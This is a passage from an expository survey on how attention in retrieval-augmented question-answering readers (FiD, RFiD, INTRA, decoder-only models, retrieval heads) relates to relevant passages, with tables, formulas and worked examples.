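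In layer 2, the gold passage supplied more of the selected tokens than any other passage throughout the answer, and most of the others supplied less than 1%. Passages the retriever ranked high also supplied more than those it ranked low. FiD gets no information about rank, so the reader must have picked up the difference from the text. The high-ranked distractors may look more like evidence, or some may be unlabelled supporting passages.

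The same analysis gives weaker evidence on Natural Questions and on MS MARCO, a dataset of Bing queries, because for these datasets Berchansky and colleagues used the gold passage itself as the target answer. The gold passage's fraction stayed high in the lower layers from about the tenth token onwards, but a reader trained to reproduce a passage has to look at it to find the next word, so this may show only that the reader was copying. ELI5 is the better test of whether the reader finds evidence, because its targets are answers that people posted on the forum.

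### How strong the preference is

Wang and colleagues measured the preference as a ratio. They were trying to fix a kind of error they illustrate with a question about Disney's Art of Animation Resort. Only one of the 100 retrieved passages was about the resort, while many were about the similarly named "Art of Disney Animation". The FiD reader took its incorrect answer, "March 16, 2002", from the latter.

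RFiD, a modified version of the FiD reader, adds a small classifier that predicts from each passage's encoded first token whether the passage contains an accepted answer. The model appends one of two learned vectors to the encoded passage, depending on the prediction, and the decoder can attend to this vector along with the text. Training adds the classifier's loss to FiD's usual loss.

To compare the two readers, Wang and colleagues summed the attention on each passage over its tokens and over all decoder layers. If $A_{q,p}$ is this sum for passage $p$ and question $q$, their ratio is

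$$r = \frac{\dfrac{1}{N}\sum_q \dfrac{1}{|P_q^+|}\sum_{p\in P_q^+} A_{q,p}}{\dfrac{1}{N}\sum_q \dfrac{1}{|P_q^-|}\sum_{p\in P_q^-} A_{q,p}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $P_q^+$ is the set of retrieved passages that contain an accepted answer, and $P_q^-$ is the set of those that don't. A reader with no preference would have a ratio of 1.

| Reader | Ratio, Natural Questions | Ratio, TriviaQA | EM, Natural Questions | EM, TriviaQA |
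|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD-base | 3.71 | 2.14 | 50.3 | 69.0 |
| RFiD-base | 4.31 | 2.32 | 50.7 | 69.6 |
| FiD-large | 3.82 | 2.17 | 52.8 | 71.9 |
| RFiD-large, no appended vector | 4.02 | 2.26 | 53.4 | 72.2 |
| RFiD-large | 4.41 | 2.52 | 54.3 | 72.6 |

A ratio of 3.82 is a clear preference, but most of the reader's attention can still fall on the distractors. If one passage in a hundred contained the answer and received 3.82 times as much attention as each of the others, it would receive 3.7% of the total. If ten of the hundred contained the answer, they would receive 30% between them.

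RFiD-large's ratio is 0.59 higher than FiD-large's on Natural Questions (the paper's text gives 0.39, which doesn't match its table) and 0.35 higher on TriviaQA. This is roughly as expected, because RFiD's training labels come from the same string rule that defines the positive passages in the ratio. Accuracy also rose, which suggests that the extra attention was useful or at least harmless. But Wang and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so small gains, such as the base model's gain of 0.4 EM on Natural Questions, could easily be noise.

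The table also shows that the ratio is a poor guide to accuracy across model sizes. On Natural Questions, RFiD-base has a higher ratio than FiD-large (4.31 against 3.82), but its EM is 2.1 points lower. The large model's advantage therefore comes mostly from something other than a stronger preference for passages that contain the answer.

All the ratios are lower on TriviaQA, which may be partly due to the labels. TriviaQA lists many alternative forms of each answer, so more passages match the string rule, probably including more that mention the answer by accident. A reader that correctly gives those passages little attention gets a lower ratio. The ratio is also an average over questions, so it can hide large differences between them.

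Oh and Thorne looked at questions where a distractor harms the model's answer. They gave FiD-large 20 passages from DPR, one at a time, and called a passage helpful if adding it turned a wrong answer into a right one and harmful if it did the reverse. In 1,091 cases with a harmful passage, a helpful passage had the highest attention in 40.6% and a harmful one in 26.3%. In the remaining third, the most-attended passage was neither helpful nor harmful.

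With 20 passages, any given one would come first 5% of the time by chance. Both helpful and harmful passages seem to come first far more often than chance, even allowing for questions that have several of either kind. High attention therefore seems to mark passages that influence the answer, including those that make it wrong. The difference between helpful and harmful passages is probably understated, because about half of the wrong answers that Oh and Thorne checked by hand were acceptable. Some of the "harmful" passages were therefore good evidence for an answer missing from the dataset.

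### The effect of the training passages

How selective a reader is depends partly on the passages it saw in training. Akimoto and colleagues trained FiD readers from T5-base on Natural Questions with ten passages per question, varying only whether one, two or three of them were relevant. They trained each version with three random seeds, then tested it with three relevant passages among ten and three among sixty.

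Akimoto and colleagues added up the attention weights on all the relevant passages in each layer at the step where the decoder writes the first answer token. The table gives these shares as percentages for some layers. If every passage received equal weight, the share would be 30% with ten passages and 5% with sixty.

| | 3 of 10 relevant; trained on 1 in 10 | Trained on 2 in 10 | Trained on 3 in 10 | 3 of 60 relevant; trained on 1 in 10 | Trained on 2 in 10 | Trained on 3 in 10 |
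|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 31.5 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Layer 3 | 33.6 | 34.5 | 33.7 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Layer 6 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 33.9 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Layer 7 | 47.4 | 45.6 | 41.1 | 13.7 | 10.7 | 8.5 |
| Layer 9 | 56.3 | 51.9 | 47.4 | 21.8 | 15.1 | 11.3 |
| Layer 11 | 53.4 | 49.8 | 45.6 | 19.0 | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| Layer 12 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 39.1 | 15.7 | 11.4 | 9.5 |
| EM | 88.6 | 92.2 | 93.0 | 70.3 | 63.5 | 48.0 |

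The first five layers barely distinguish relevant from irrelevant passages. A preference for relevant passages appears abruptly at layer 7, is strongest around layers 9 and 10, and weakens in the last layer. From layer 6 onwards, the reader trained with one relevant passage gives relevant passages more attention than any other reader does, and the reader trained with three gives them the least.

The relevant passages get a much smaller share of the attention when there are sixty passages than when there are ten, because attention is spread over 57 irrelevant passages instead of seven. But the selective reader gives each relevant passage more attention relative to an irrelevant one. At layer 9, the reader trained on one in ten gives a relevant passage 3.0 times as much attention as an irrelevant one when there are ten passages, and 5.3 times as much when there are sixty.

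Akimoto and colleagues suggest that noisy training contexts force a reader to concentrate on selecting passages. The reader is trained only to produce the right answer, without labels showing which passages are relevant. Suppose it starts by attending to all ten passages equally. Three relevant passages then supply 30% of the weighted average that reaches the decoder, and they all support the same answer. A single relevant passage supplies only 10%, which nine others on similar subjects can easily outweigh. The reader will get more of these questions wrong until it puts more weight on the relevant passage, so training shifts its attention further toward that passage.

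This selectivity is a disadvantage when there is plenty of evidence. With three relevant passages among ten, the reader that attended to them most had the lowest EM, 88.6 against 93.0 for the least selective reader. With three among sixty, the order reversed, and the most selective reader led by 22 points.

Akimoto and colleagues conjecture that a very selective reader overlooks some of the relevant passages, and their attention-reweighting experiments partly support this. The attention at layer 9 is also consistent with the conjecture. In readers trained on noisier contexts, the distribution of attention on relevant passages had a longer tail, with a few passages receiving very large shares. A reader that learned to look for one good passage may focus on one and neglect the others.

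These measurements probably overstate how easy the passages usually are to separate. The team's labelling was meant to remove passages that contain the answer only by accident, like the sentence about Lovelace's death in London, so the readers rarely saw them. All the readers were the same small size, and Akimoto and colleagues leave open whether larger ones respond to their training contexts in the same way.

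### Why the studies favour different layers

Berchansky and colleagues found the gold passage most prominent in layers 2 and 3, where Akimoto and colleagues found almost no preference for it. Both used base-sized FiD readers with 12 decoder layers. The results may be compatible, because the two teams counted different things, at different points in the answer, and for different kinds of answer.

Counting top tokens ignores how much attention each one gets. Suppose there are 100 passages of 250 tokens each, so the top 10% contains 2,500 tokens. If every gold token in an early layer has 1.2 times the average weight and all other tokens have slightly less than the average, all 250 gold tokens are in the top 10%. The gold fraction is then at its maximum of 10%, although the gold passage receives only 1.2% of the attention. Now suppose that in a late layer five gold tokens receive 30% of the attention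 and the other 245 fall outside the top 10%. The gold fraction is 5 in 2,500, or 0.2%, well below the 1% expected by chance. The gold passage therefore scores much lower in the late layer by token count, even though it receives far more attention there.

The position in the answer at which attention is measured matters too. Akimoto and colleagues measured it at the first step, when the decoder has received only its start token and the early layers have little information for picking out a passage. By the twentieth token, the decoder has received about a sentence of its own answer. In the translation model that Kobayashi and colleagues studied, early layers tended to attend to the source word that matched the decoder's latest input word. If FiD's early layers do something similar, they would attend to passages that share words with the answer so far, and the gold passage would often be one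 of them.

Long answers also tend to start with words that need no evidence. Berchansky and colleagues print two answers from their FiD reader that begin "I'm not sure what you mean" and "It isn't". A Wikipedia passage gives little help in choosing "I'm", so it makes sense that attention to the gold passage rises only later. In a short factual answer, the first token is usually part of the name or date itself, so the decoder has to find the right passage before it writes anything. A preference for the gold passage in layers 7 to 11 would come early enough to help choose that token.

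Neither team applied the other's measure to its own reader, so these explanations are untested. Computing both measures at the first and twentieth tokens of the same answers would do much to settle the matter.

Averaging over layers can hide much of the preference for relevant passages. For the reader trained on one relevant passage in ten, the relevant passages' share was 56.3% at layer 9 but averaged 41.7% over all 12 layers. Using only the last layer, as Xu and colleagues did, would give 42.9%. Wang and colleagues' ratio sums over all layers, so it may also understate the preference in the layers where it is strongest.

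### Searching with the decoder's queries

If attention identifies relevant passages, it should also help find them. Izacard and Grave's work on training retrievers gives an early indication of how much information attention carries. In one experiment, they started with BERT, untrained for retrieval, which placed a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for only 4.8% of the questions in Natural Questions. They trained a reader on the retrieved passages, trained the retriever to reproduce the reader's attention scores, retrieved new passages, and repeated the cycle. The figure rose to 67.8% after three rounds. On TriviaQA, it rose from 4.6% to 76.4% after four.

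That method still needs a separate retriever, because the reader can only attend to passages it has been given. *Retrieval from Within* (Hoffer, Blau and colleagues, 2026) introduces INTRA, a system that removes the separate retriever by comparing the decoder's queries directly with every passage in the collection.

INTRA uses T5Gemma 2, an encoder-decoder model that Google DeepMind adapted from its decoder-only Gemma 3, in a version with about four billion parameters in each half. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025), in *T5Gemma 2*, merged the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention, so the passages' tokens and the answer's earlier tokens share a single softmax. In the attention maps, the weights on the passages therefore no longer add up to one, and a passage can lose weight because the decoder attends more to its own text. INTRA's search avoids this complication because it uses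 the scores before the softmax.

The search has four steps:

1. The encoder processes each passage in the collection once, and the system stores the resulting vectors.
2. BM25 selects ten passages as a starting context.
3. The decoder reads the question, followed by 64 learned vectors called retrieval tokens, and attends to the starting context. At each retrieval token, every layer and head produces a query.
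4. The system combines these queries into 16 vectors, using learned weights for the layers and heads, and compares them with every stored passage.

The comparison is a dot product, as in ordinary attention. Normally each layer would need its own keys for every passage, because each has its own matrix $W_K$. Hoffer and colleagues avoid this by moving the matrix to the other side of the product:

$$q\cdot(W_K k) = (W_K^\top q)\cdot k$$

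One stored copy of $k$ then serves every layer. If $u_1,\dots,u_{16}$ are the combined queries and $k_{i,b}$ are the vectors for passage $i$, each of length $d$, the passage's score is

$$s_i = \sum_{a=1}^{16}\max_b \frac{u_a\cdot k_{i,b}}{\sqrt d}$$

For each query, the system counts only the best match in the passage, whereas Izacard and Grave averaged over all the passage's tokens. To save computation, it averages neighbouring token vectors, leaving seven per passage, which loses some detail. In a test with four combined queries instead of 16, using the full set of about 130 vectors per passage rather than seven raised the share of HotpotQA questions with complete evidence in the top five from 59.9% to 71.2%.

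Hoffer and colleagues tested INTRA on a collection of 759,000 passages. Three of their four datasets (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue) have questions that require combining several passages. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of questions for which the top five passages included every gold passage, and the second is the EM of the same T5Gemma 2 reader using that method's passages. BGE and Qwen3 are dense retrievers, which compare vectors as DPR does.

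| Retrieval method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 32.2 / 40.5 | 17.4 / 41.7 | 3.4 / 7.7 | 14.0 / 43.4 |
| BGE-large | 54.8 / 41.9 | 30.9 / 46.1 | 6.5 / 10.8 | 29.6 / 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B with reranker | 48.8 / 41.6 | 35.4 / 46.8 | 10.1 / 13.3 | 31.9 / 55.1 |
| INTRA | 70.1 / 48.8 | 50.2 / 52.3 | 16.9 / 13.9 | 30.7 / 53.7 |

INTRA finds complete evidence much more often than the other methods on the three multi-passage datasets, and it kept this advantage when searching 21 million Wikipedia passages. On Natural Questions, it performs about as well as the best dense retriever. Recall there is low partly because the test questions have an average of 6.5 passages labeled as gold, so the top five results often can't include them all, even though one passage may be enough to answer.

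Much of the advantage depends on the starting context. Without it, the share of HotpotQA questions for which INTRA found complete evidence fell from 70.1% to 40.7%, which is better than BM25 but worse than BGE. This makes sense for two-step questions, because a decoder asked for the birthplace of Ada Lovelace's father can form a more useful query once it has read that her father was Lord Byron.

A comparison with a specialised retriever, NV-ColEmbed-v2, fits this explanation. On 5,288 two-step questions from HotpotQA, INTRA's top ten included the passage with the answer more often than NV-ColEmbed-v2's (73.9% against 61.9%) but the bridge passage less often (84.0% against 91.1%). The bridge passage usually resembles the question, so it is easy to find by similarity. The passage with the answer may share few words with the question, and INTRA seems to find it by using what the decoder has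 already processed. A leave-one-out analysis, which removes passages one at a time, also links INTRA's highest scores to passages the answer depends on.

These results suggest that the decoder's queries contain a good deal of information about which passages it needs, including passages it has not yet seen. As a control, Hoffer and colleagues compared the encoder's vectors for the question with the same stored passages. This comparison found complete evidence for only 36.1% of the HotpotQA questions, so the stored vectors alone can't account for INTRA's 70.1%. But the control had no retrieval tokens, so part of the difference must come from training them.

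That training limits what the results imply about ordinary attention maps. Hoffer and colleagues first trained the decoder to answer questions from contexts that mixed gold passages and distractors. They then froze it and used gold labels to train the retrieval tokens and the weights for layers and heads, about 164,000 parameters in all. The decoder has billions, so most of the ability to match queries to passages was probably there already. But the system learned from the labels which queries, layers and heads to use. A plain average of the same decoder's attention while it writes an answer might rank the passages much less well.

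## Readers without separate cross-attention

Most current readers are decoder-only models, which have no encoder and therefore no cross-attention. The documents, the question and the answer form one sequence, and the same self-attention layers process all of it. The nearest equivalent of a cross-attention map is a block of the self-attention map, with question or answer tokens as rows and document tokens as columns. This block is as easy to draw as a map for FiD, but its weights are harder to interpret, because tokens in one document can attend to other documents and the documents share the attention weight with everything else in the prompt.

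### Self-attention in place of cross-attention

A decoder-only model has a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Engineers therefore usually put the documents before the question, so that the question's tokens can attend to them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadRank*, use these weights to rank documents. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight from token $i$ to token $j$ in one head, a document $d$ has the score

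$$\alpha_d = \frac{1}{|I_q|}\sum_{i\in I_q}\sum_{j\in I_d} A_{ij}$$

where $I_q$ is the set of question tokens and $I_d$ the set of the document's tokens. This is the document's attention share, averaged over the question's tokens. Other researchers use only the row of the last prompt token, from which the model produces the first token of the answer.

As in T5Gemma 2, the weights on the documents don't add up to one, because some of the weight falls on the rest of the sequence. There are also far more weights to summarise. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, has 1,024 heads, so with a 128,000-token prompt it computes about 131 million weights for each token it writes.

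The order of the prompt also limits what a document's vectors can contain. In FiD, the passages' keys contain information about the question. When the question comes last, a decoder-only model computes the documents' keys and values without access to the question, so only the queries can depend on it. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) put the question both before and after the documents. This helped a great deal on an artificial task in which models had to look up one of 300 random identifiers. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy had been as low as 45.6% for some positions of the identifier, and it rose to 100%. The change made little difference when models answered questions about 20 Wikipedia passages.

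The vectors for later documents can also contain information from earlier ones. Suppose the second document says that Ada Lovelace's father was Lord Byron, and the fifth says that Byron was born in London. When the model processes "Byron" in the fifth document, it can attend to the second, so the vector for "Byron" may already contain the fact that he was Lovelace's father. An answer token that attends only to the fifth document may then receive information from both, but the attention map shows only the fifth. In FiD, a passage's total weight at least refers to that passage alone, but in a decoder-only reader this is true only of the first document.

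This mixing can do harm, at least in training. Developers usually pack unrelated documents into one training sequence, and the causal mask lets each document attend to the ones before it. In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) compared this practice with a mask that confines attention to the current document. They trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on sequences of 8,192 tokens and tested what the models had memorised. With the stricter mask, EM rose from 5.1 to 6.9 on Natural Questions and from 10.9 to 15.1 on TriviaQA.

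An early attempt to train a retriever on self-attention gave mixed results. In *Unveiling the Magic*, Li, Zhang and Zhang (2024) followed Atlas in training a retriever to reproduce the reader's attention, but their reader was Falcon-1b, a decoder-only model with about one billion parameters. They applied Atlas's passage score to the self-attention weights, summing over tokens instead of averaging. They then measured the hit rate, which reflects how often the retriever's top five passages contained an accepted answer.

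| Retriever | Hit rate, Natural Questions | Hit rate, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.391 | 0.516 |
| Trained with an untuned reader | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| Trained with a tuned reader | 0.645 | 0.643 |

The untuned reader ruined a retriever that had worked reasonably well, whereas the reader first tuned to answer questions from the original retriever's passages improved it considerably.

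The two readers' attention differed less than their results. On Natural Questions, the 5% of tokens most similar to the answer received an average score of 0.039 from the untuned Falcon and 0.052 from the tuned one. A feedback loop may have magnified the difference in results, because the untuned reader and the retriever trained together. A slightly worse retriever would supply worse passages, and attention over five useless passages provides little training signal. The 0.030 result is therefore good evidence against training on an untuned model's attention, but weaker evidence that a single attention map from such a model is worthless. Falcon-1b is also very small by current standards, and Li, Zhang and Zhang did not test larger decoder-only readers.

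### Attention sinks and the model's own notes

In a decoder-only model, the first token often becomes an attention sink, which can make a comparison with the uniform share misleading. Suppose 20 equally long documents make up 95% of a prompt, and a head gives 0.80 of its attention to the first token, 0.15 to the documents and 0.05 to the rest. If the gold document receives 0.03, it gets four times as much attention as the average document but still less than its uniform share of the whole prompt, 0.0475. Computing the uniform share from the documents' attention alone (0.15 / 20 = 0.0075) avoids this problem.

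If the prompt begins with a document, the sink may fall inside it, and the map will show strong attention to that document regardless of its content. Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* by starting the prompt with a short fixed instruction, so that the sink falls there instead.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text becomes part of the sequence. A model may copy a fact from a document into its reasoning and later attend to the copy instead of the document. In their main experiment, Ho and colleagues tracked when models needed the documents by splitting long inputs into numbered segments of about 2,000 tokens and asking models to state, as they reasoned, whether they needed all the segments, particular ones or none. Software then masked the segments the model had not selected.

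In their example, a user asks how long after its founding a company went public. The model reads all the segments, copies the founding year (2003) from the second and the year the company went public (2011) from the seventh, and then subtracts 2003 from 2011 with every segment masked. An attention map of the subtraction step would show no attention to either document, although the answer depends on both.

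Across 15 long-context tasks, this procedure lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 85.1% for Gemma-4-31B and from 84.9% to 82.8% for Qwen-3.6-27B, two recent open models. Over all the tokens they wrote, the models attended to only about half of the preceding tokens in total. So both models can do much of their work using a few segments and their own notes. These results don't show where the models attend when nothing is masked, and Ho and colleagues chose tasks that suited the method. They also turned off the models' built-in reasoning mode, because the models didn't follow the procedure in it. Still, if a model reasons in writing, the rows for its notes are a better place to look for attention to the gold document than the rows for its final answer.

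### Where the document stands in the prompt

Unlike FiD, a decoder-only reader can change its answer when a document moves, because the move changes the document's position numbers and the earlier text its tokens can attend to.

Liu and colleagues tested how the position of the answer-bearing passage affects accuracy, using 2,655 questions from Natural Questions. They gave models 10, 20 or 30 passages, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied its position in the prompt. The distractors were hard because a retriever had chosen the most relevant passages that lacked the answer. Most models did best when the answer-bearing passage came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly with only that passage and 56.1% with no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer-bearing one in its worst position, it scored lower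 than with no passages.

The effect of the gold passage's position depended on the model. Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters did better only when the passage was near the end of the prompt, while the versions with 13 and 70 billion did better when it was near either end. The accuracy of Flan-UL2, an encoder-decoder model, varied by only 1.9 percentage points across positions on inputs no longer than those in its training. On longer inputs, it also did worse when the gold passage was in the middle. Unlike FiD, Flan-UL2 encodes all the passages together, so its answers can depend on their order.

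Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, looked for the same pattern in the attention weights. They gave Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, 20 documents and averaged the weights over each document's tokens and all layers and heads. Documents at both ends received more attention than those in the middle, even after Hsieh and colleagues had shuffled them. The tenth document also received more attention when it was the gold one than when it was a random one from the set. The weights therefore reflected both relevance and position, and Hsieh and colleagues modelled them as a sum:

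$$\text{attention}(d,k) = \text{relevance}(d) + \text{bias}(k) + \text{noise}$$

Here $k$ is the document's position. To estimate the bias, they put the same dummy document in each position and measured how much attention it received there. Subtracting the dummy's attention from that of a real document in the same position removes the bias and leaves the relevance, apart from noise and a constant that is the same for every document. Suppose the first document has a mean weight of 0.009 and the tenth has 0.005. If the dummy gets 0.008 in the first position and 0.002 in the tenth, the calibrated values are 0.001 and 0.003, and the tenth document now ranks higher.

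Hsieh and colleagues tested this with the gold document in the middle of the prompt. Among 20 documents, the uncorrected weights placed it in the top three for 20.5% of the questions, where chance is 15%, and the calibrated weights did so for 68.3%. With ten documents, calibration raised the figure from 36.4% to 74.3%, where chance is 30%. The uncorrected weights were thus nearly useless for finding a gold document in the middle, even though they contained a good deal of information about relevance. The additive model is only an approximation. If attention differences between two documents were the same in every position, their rank correlation across positions would be 1, but the measured correlation was 0.76.

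Newer models depend much less on position. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the answer-bearing document at five positions among 20 documents and recorded the difference between each model's best and worst scores. In English this was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. With 500 questions per position, 2.1 points is ten or eleven questions, and much of a difference that small could be chance. The difference was larger in some other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. The paper also reports that position barely affects models with extended reasoning. That would make sense if these models copy the evidence into their reasoning, which is close to the answer wherever the document was.

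Position may still matter when documents disagree. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports that earlier evidence contributed more to the output in all seven models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude-4.5-Sonnet. The two results are compatible, because a model may find a single gold document anywhere and still favour the earlier of two conflicting ones. The order of retrieved passages may also matter less in practice because a favourable position helps a distractor as much as it helps the gold passage, so the effects largely cancel, a finding that *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) attributes to Cuconasu and colleagues. None of these results establishes that attention has become even across positions. Accuracy can stay level when attention varies, and companies don't release the attention weights of GPT-5.2 or Claude.

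### Retrieval heads

Averaging attention over all heads mixes a few heads that look up relevant text with many that do something else. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) called the heads that look up relevant text retrieval heads and detected them with a copying test. They inserted a short answer, the "needle", into a long, irrelevant text and asked the model a question that required it to repeat the needle. They counted a token as copied by a head if, when the model wrote that token, the head gave its highest attention weight to the same token in the inserted needle. A head's retrieval score is the fraction of the needle's tokens that it copied.

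Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and between 45% and 73% scored zero. The proportions were similar in all the models, and the high-scoring heads were already present before instruction tuning. Some heads retrieved in almost any context, while others did so only for certain tokens or texts.

The copying test misses heads that find relevant text without repeating it, for example when the answer paraphrases a document. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) instead selects *query-focused* heads, based on how much attention the question's tokens give to the relevant document in realistic tasks. Wang and colleagues compared these heads with those chosen by the copying test in their HeadRank experiments, in which Qwen3-4B reordered BM25's top 40 documents on 11 benchmarks. They measured the rankings with NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant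 documents are nearer the top and has a maximum of 100.

| Source of the ranking | Average NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| BM25's original order | 38.8 |
| Heads chosen by the copying test | 38.5 |
| All heads | 40.1 |
| Query-focused heads | 44.7 |

Ranking documents with the heads that copy best was no better than keeping BM25's order, and slightly worse than averaging over all heads. An attention map limited to "retrieval heads" may therefore be more or less informative than an average over all heads, depending on how the researchers chose them.

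The choice of heads also depends on context length. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), a study of models that process both text and images, only 71% of the text retrieval heads detected at 128,000 tokens were also detected at 8,000. Researchers who choose heads on short prompts and then inspect long ones may be looking at some of the wrong heads.

### What HeadMem's heads look for

In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) used retrieval heads to search long documents and then examined what the heads respond to. To choose the heads, they first computed each head's keys for a text, in chunks of 4,096 tokens, without any question. They then gave the model only the question and compared the resulting queries with the stored keys. They ranked the heads by how much softmax weight each put on the answer's tokens, averaged over the question's tokens and over 80 test questions, and in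 Llama-3.1-8B they kept the top 16 of 1,024.

These heads are good at finding evidence. When HeadMem used them to select 2,048 tokens from texts of 128,000 tokens, the selection included the answer for 80.9% of the questions, compared with 69.3% when BM25 selected the same number of tokens.

The heads work mainly by matching tokens. When a question token also appears in the text, the chosen Llama heads put 9.0% of its attention on the tokens that directly follow the matches, compared with 0.4% for other heads and 0.05% by chance. This helps with answering questions. For example, if the text says "the access code is 4821" and the question contains "code is", such a head will tend to attend to the number. The chosen heads in Qwen2.5-7B instead attend to the matching token itself.

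Llama also relies on these heads when it reads a whole text in the ordinary way. On texts of 32,000 tokens, masking the 16 heads lowered its score from 82.5 to 54.4. Masking 16 random heads from the same layers had little effect, with a median score of 79.3 over 23 random sets. For Qwen2.5-7B, masking its 16 chosen heads lowered the score from 71.5 to 44.1, and the median for random sets was 64.2. The comparison with random sets matters because masking any large group of heads lowers the score. Llama's median score was 48.2 with 64 random heads masked, versus 7.1 with the top 64 retrieval heads masked.

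Token matching fails when the evidence shares no token with the question. Ma and colleagues tested this with chains of variables, in which one statement gives a variable a value, the next copies it to a second variable, and so on. When the model was asked which variables hold the value, the heads found the first statement, which contains it, but not the later ones. HeadMem's selection never included all five statements of a chain. When they added the missing statements by hand, Llama's score on 128,000-token texts rose from 35.8 to 98.8, so the model could follow a chain when given all its statements. The two-step question about Ada Lovelace's father poses the same difficulty.

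The heads can also find evidence without exact word matches. On NoLiMa, a test designed so that the question and evidence share no words, Llama scored 17.9 with HeadMem's selection from 32,000-token texts and 0.3 with BM25's. Many of the 16 heads are in middle and later layers, where a token's vector contains more than the word's identity, which may let them match related meanings. The failure on chains may also be worse in HeadMem than in ordinary reading, because HeadMem's queries come from the question alone. In ordinary reading, the question tokens have already attended to the documents, which may help in the same way as INTRA's starting context.

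### Ten thousand documents at once

Even heads that find the right document can fail to do so when the collection is large enough. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small decoder-only model, to read a question and a whole collection and return the four-digit code of the relevant document. They trained it on 256 documents at a time, then tested it on MS MARCO questions with 500 to 10,000 documents, or up to about 950,000 tokens.

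To save computation, they prevented documents from attending to one another and restarted the position numbers in each. As in FiD, each document's vectors therefore don't depend on the other documents, and document order has no effect. This makes the cause of a failure easier to trace than in an ordinary reader.

Gollapudi and colleagues focused on layer 19 of 28, where the model begins to determine the first digit of its answer. Six of the layer's 16 heads carry most of the information about the gold document. The attention column in the table gives the median over these six heads, and the next two columns give the length of each part of the layer's output relative to the whole.

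| Documents | Gold document's attention | Gold content in output | Other documents' content in output | Correct code returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 95.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.018 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.2% |

(The parts point in different directions, so their relative lengths need not add up to one.) The whole output vector became only 36% shorter, so the layer was still passing on content, but from the wrong documents.

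Six other heads in the layer act as sinks. They give the gold document exactly an equal share of the weight, 1/500 with 500 documents and 1/10,000 with 10,000. This is probably because every document begins with the same tokens at the same positions, so the sink tokens have identical keys and the softmax weights them equally. Including these heads in the average would have hidden most of the fall.

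The fall has two causes, which the softmax allows us to separate. If $S_g$ is the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over the gold document's tokens and $S_o$ is the same sum over all other tokens, then the gold document's share $m$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{m}{1-m} = \ln S_g - \ln S_o$$

Between 500 and 10,000 documents, this quantity fell by 7.94, so the odds fell by a factor of about 2,800. If the added documents had scored like the earlier ones, $S_o$ would have become 20 times as large, which accounts for $\ln 20 = 3.00$ of the drop. The remaining 4.94, a factor of about 140, is most of the drop and comes from the gold document's score falling relative to the others. The larger number of documents alone would have reduced the gold document's attention from 0.82 to about 0.2, which is still a large share for one document in 10,000.

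The gold document's highest score fell from 25.3 to 13.9. The query must have changed, because a score is the product of a query and a key, and the document's keys don't depend on the other documents. (Its code does change with the size of the collection, but when Gollapudi and colleagues kept the codes fixed, the score changed by at most 0.17.) The query probably changed because the question's tokens had attended to thousands of irrelevant documents in earlier layers and absorbed some of their content. The median cosine similarity between layer 19's outputs for different questions also rose, from 0.47 at 500 documents to 0.90 at 10,000.

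The larger collections were also harder, which complicates the division into 3.00 and 4.94. The full collection contains 24 hard distractors for each of 400 questions. The smaller ones contain all 400 gold documents and a random selection of the rest, so a collection of 500 has on average only one hard distractor for every four questions. Some of the 4.94 may therefore come from the additional hard distractors per question, although these wouldn't directly lower the gold document's score.

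The model's attention scores still partly identified the gold document. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in layer 19 ranked it first for 33% of the questions, though the heads' combined ranking did so for only 6%. With 10,000 documents, the combined scores at layer 16 still placed it in the top 256 for 96.2% of the questions. When Gollapudi and colleagues let later layers attend only to those 256 documents, the model returned the correct code for 18.8% of the questions instead of 0.2%. A conventional dense retriever built from the same small model scored 20.2%.

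In a second small model, SmolLM2-360M, other content also replaced the gold content. Larger models also perform poorly at this scale, though perhaps for other reasons. Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model that predates the current Gemini 4 generation, identified the right document for 95.0% of the questions when given 500 documents and 16.2% when given 10,000. Its attention weights are not public, so Gollapudi and colleagues could not check whether its attention to the gold document had collapsed in the same way.

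## Whether attending to a passage means using it

In the tests with thousands of documents, the model stopped returning the right code as its attention to the gold document fell. It is harder to argue in the other direction, from high attention to the conclusion that the model used the document. Suppose a FiD reader answers "London" when asked where Ada Lovelace was born, and most of the weight in its attention map falls on the passage that gives her birthplace. To conclude that the reader found the answer there, one has to accept four claims:

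1. The weights on the gold passage are high.
2. The vectors that the decoder reads at those positions carry that passage's content.
3. That content affects the answer.
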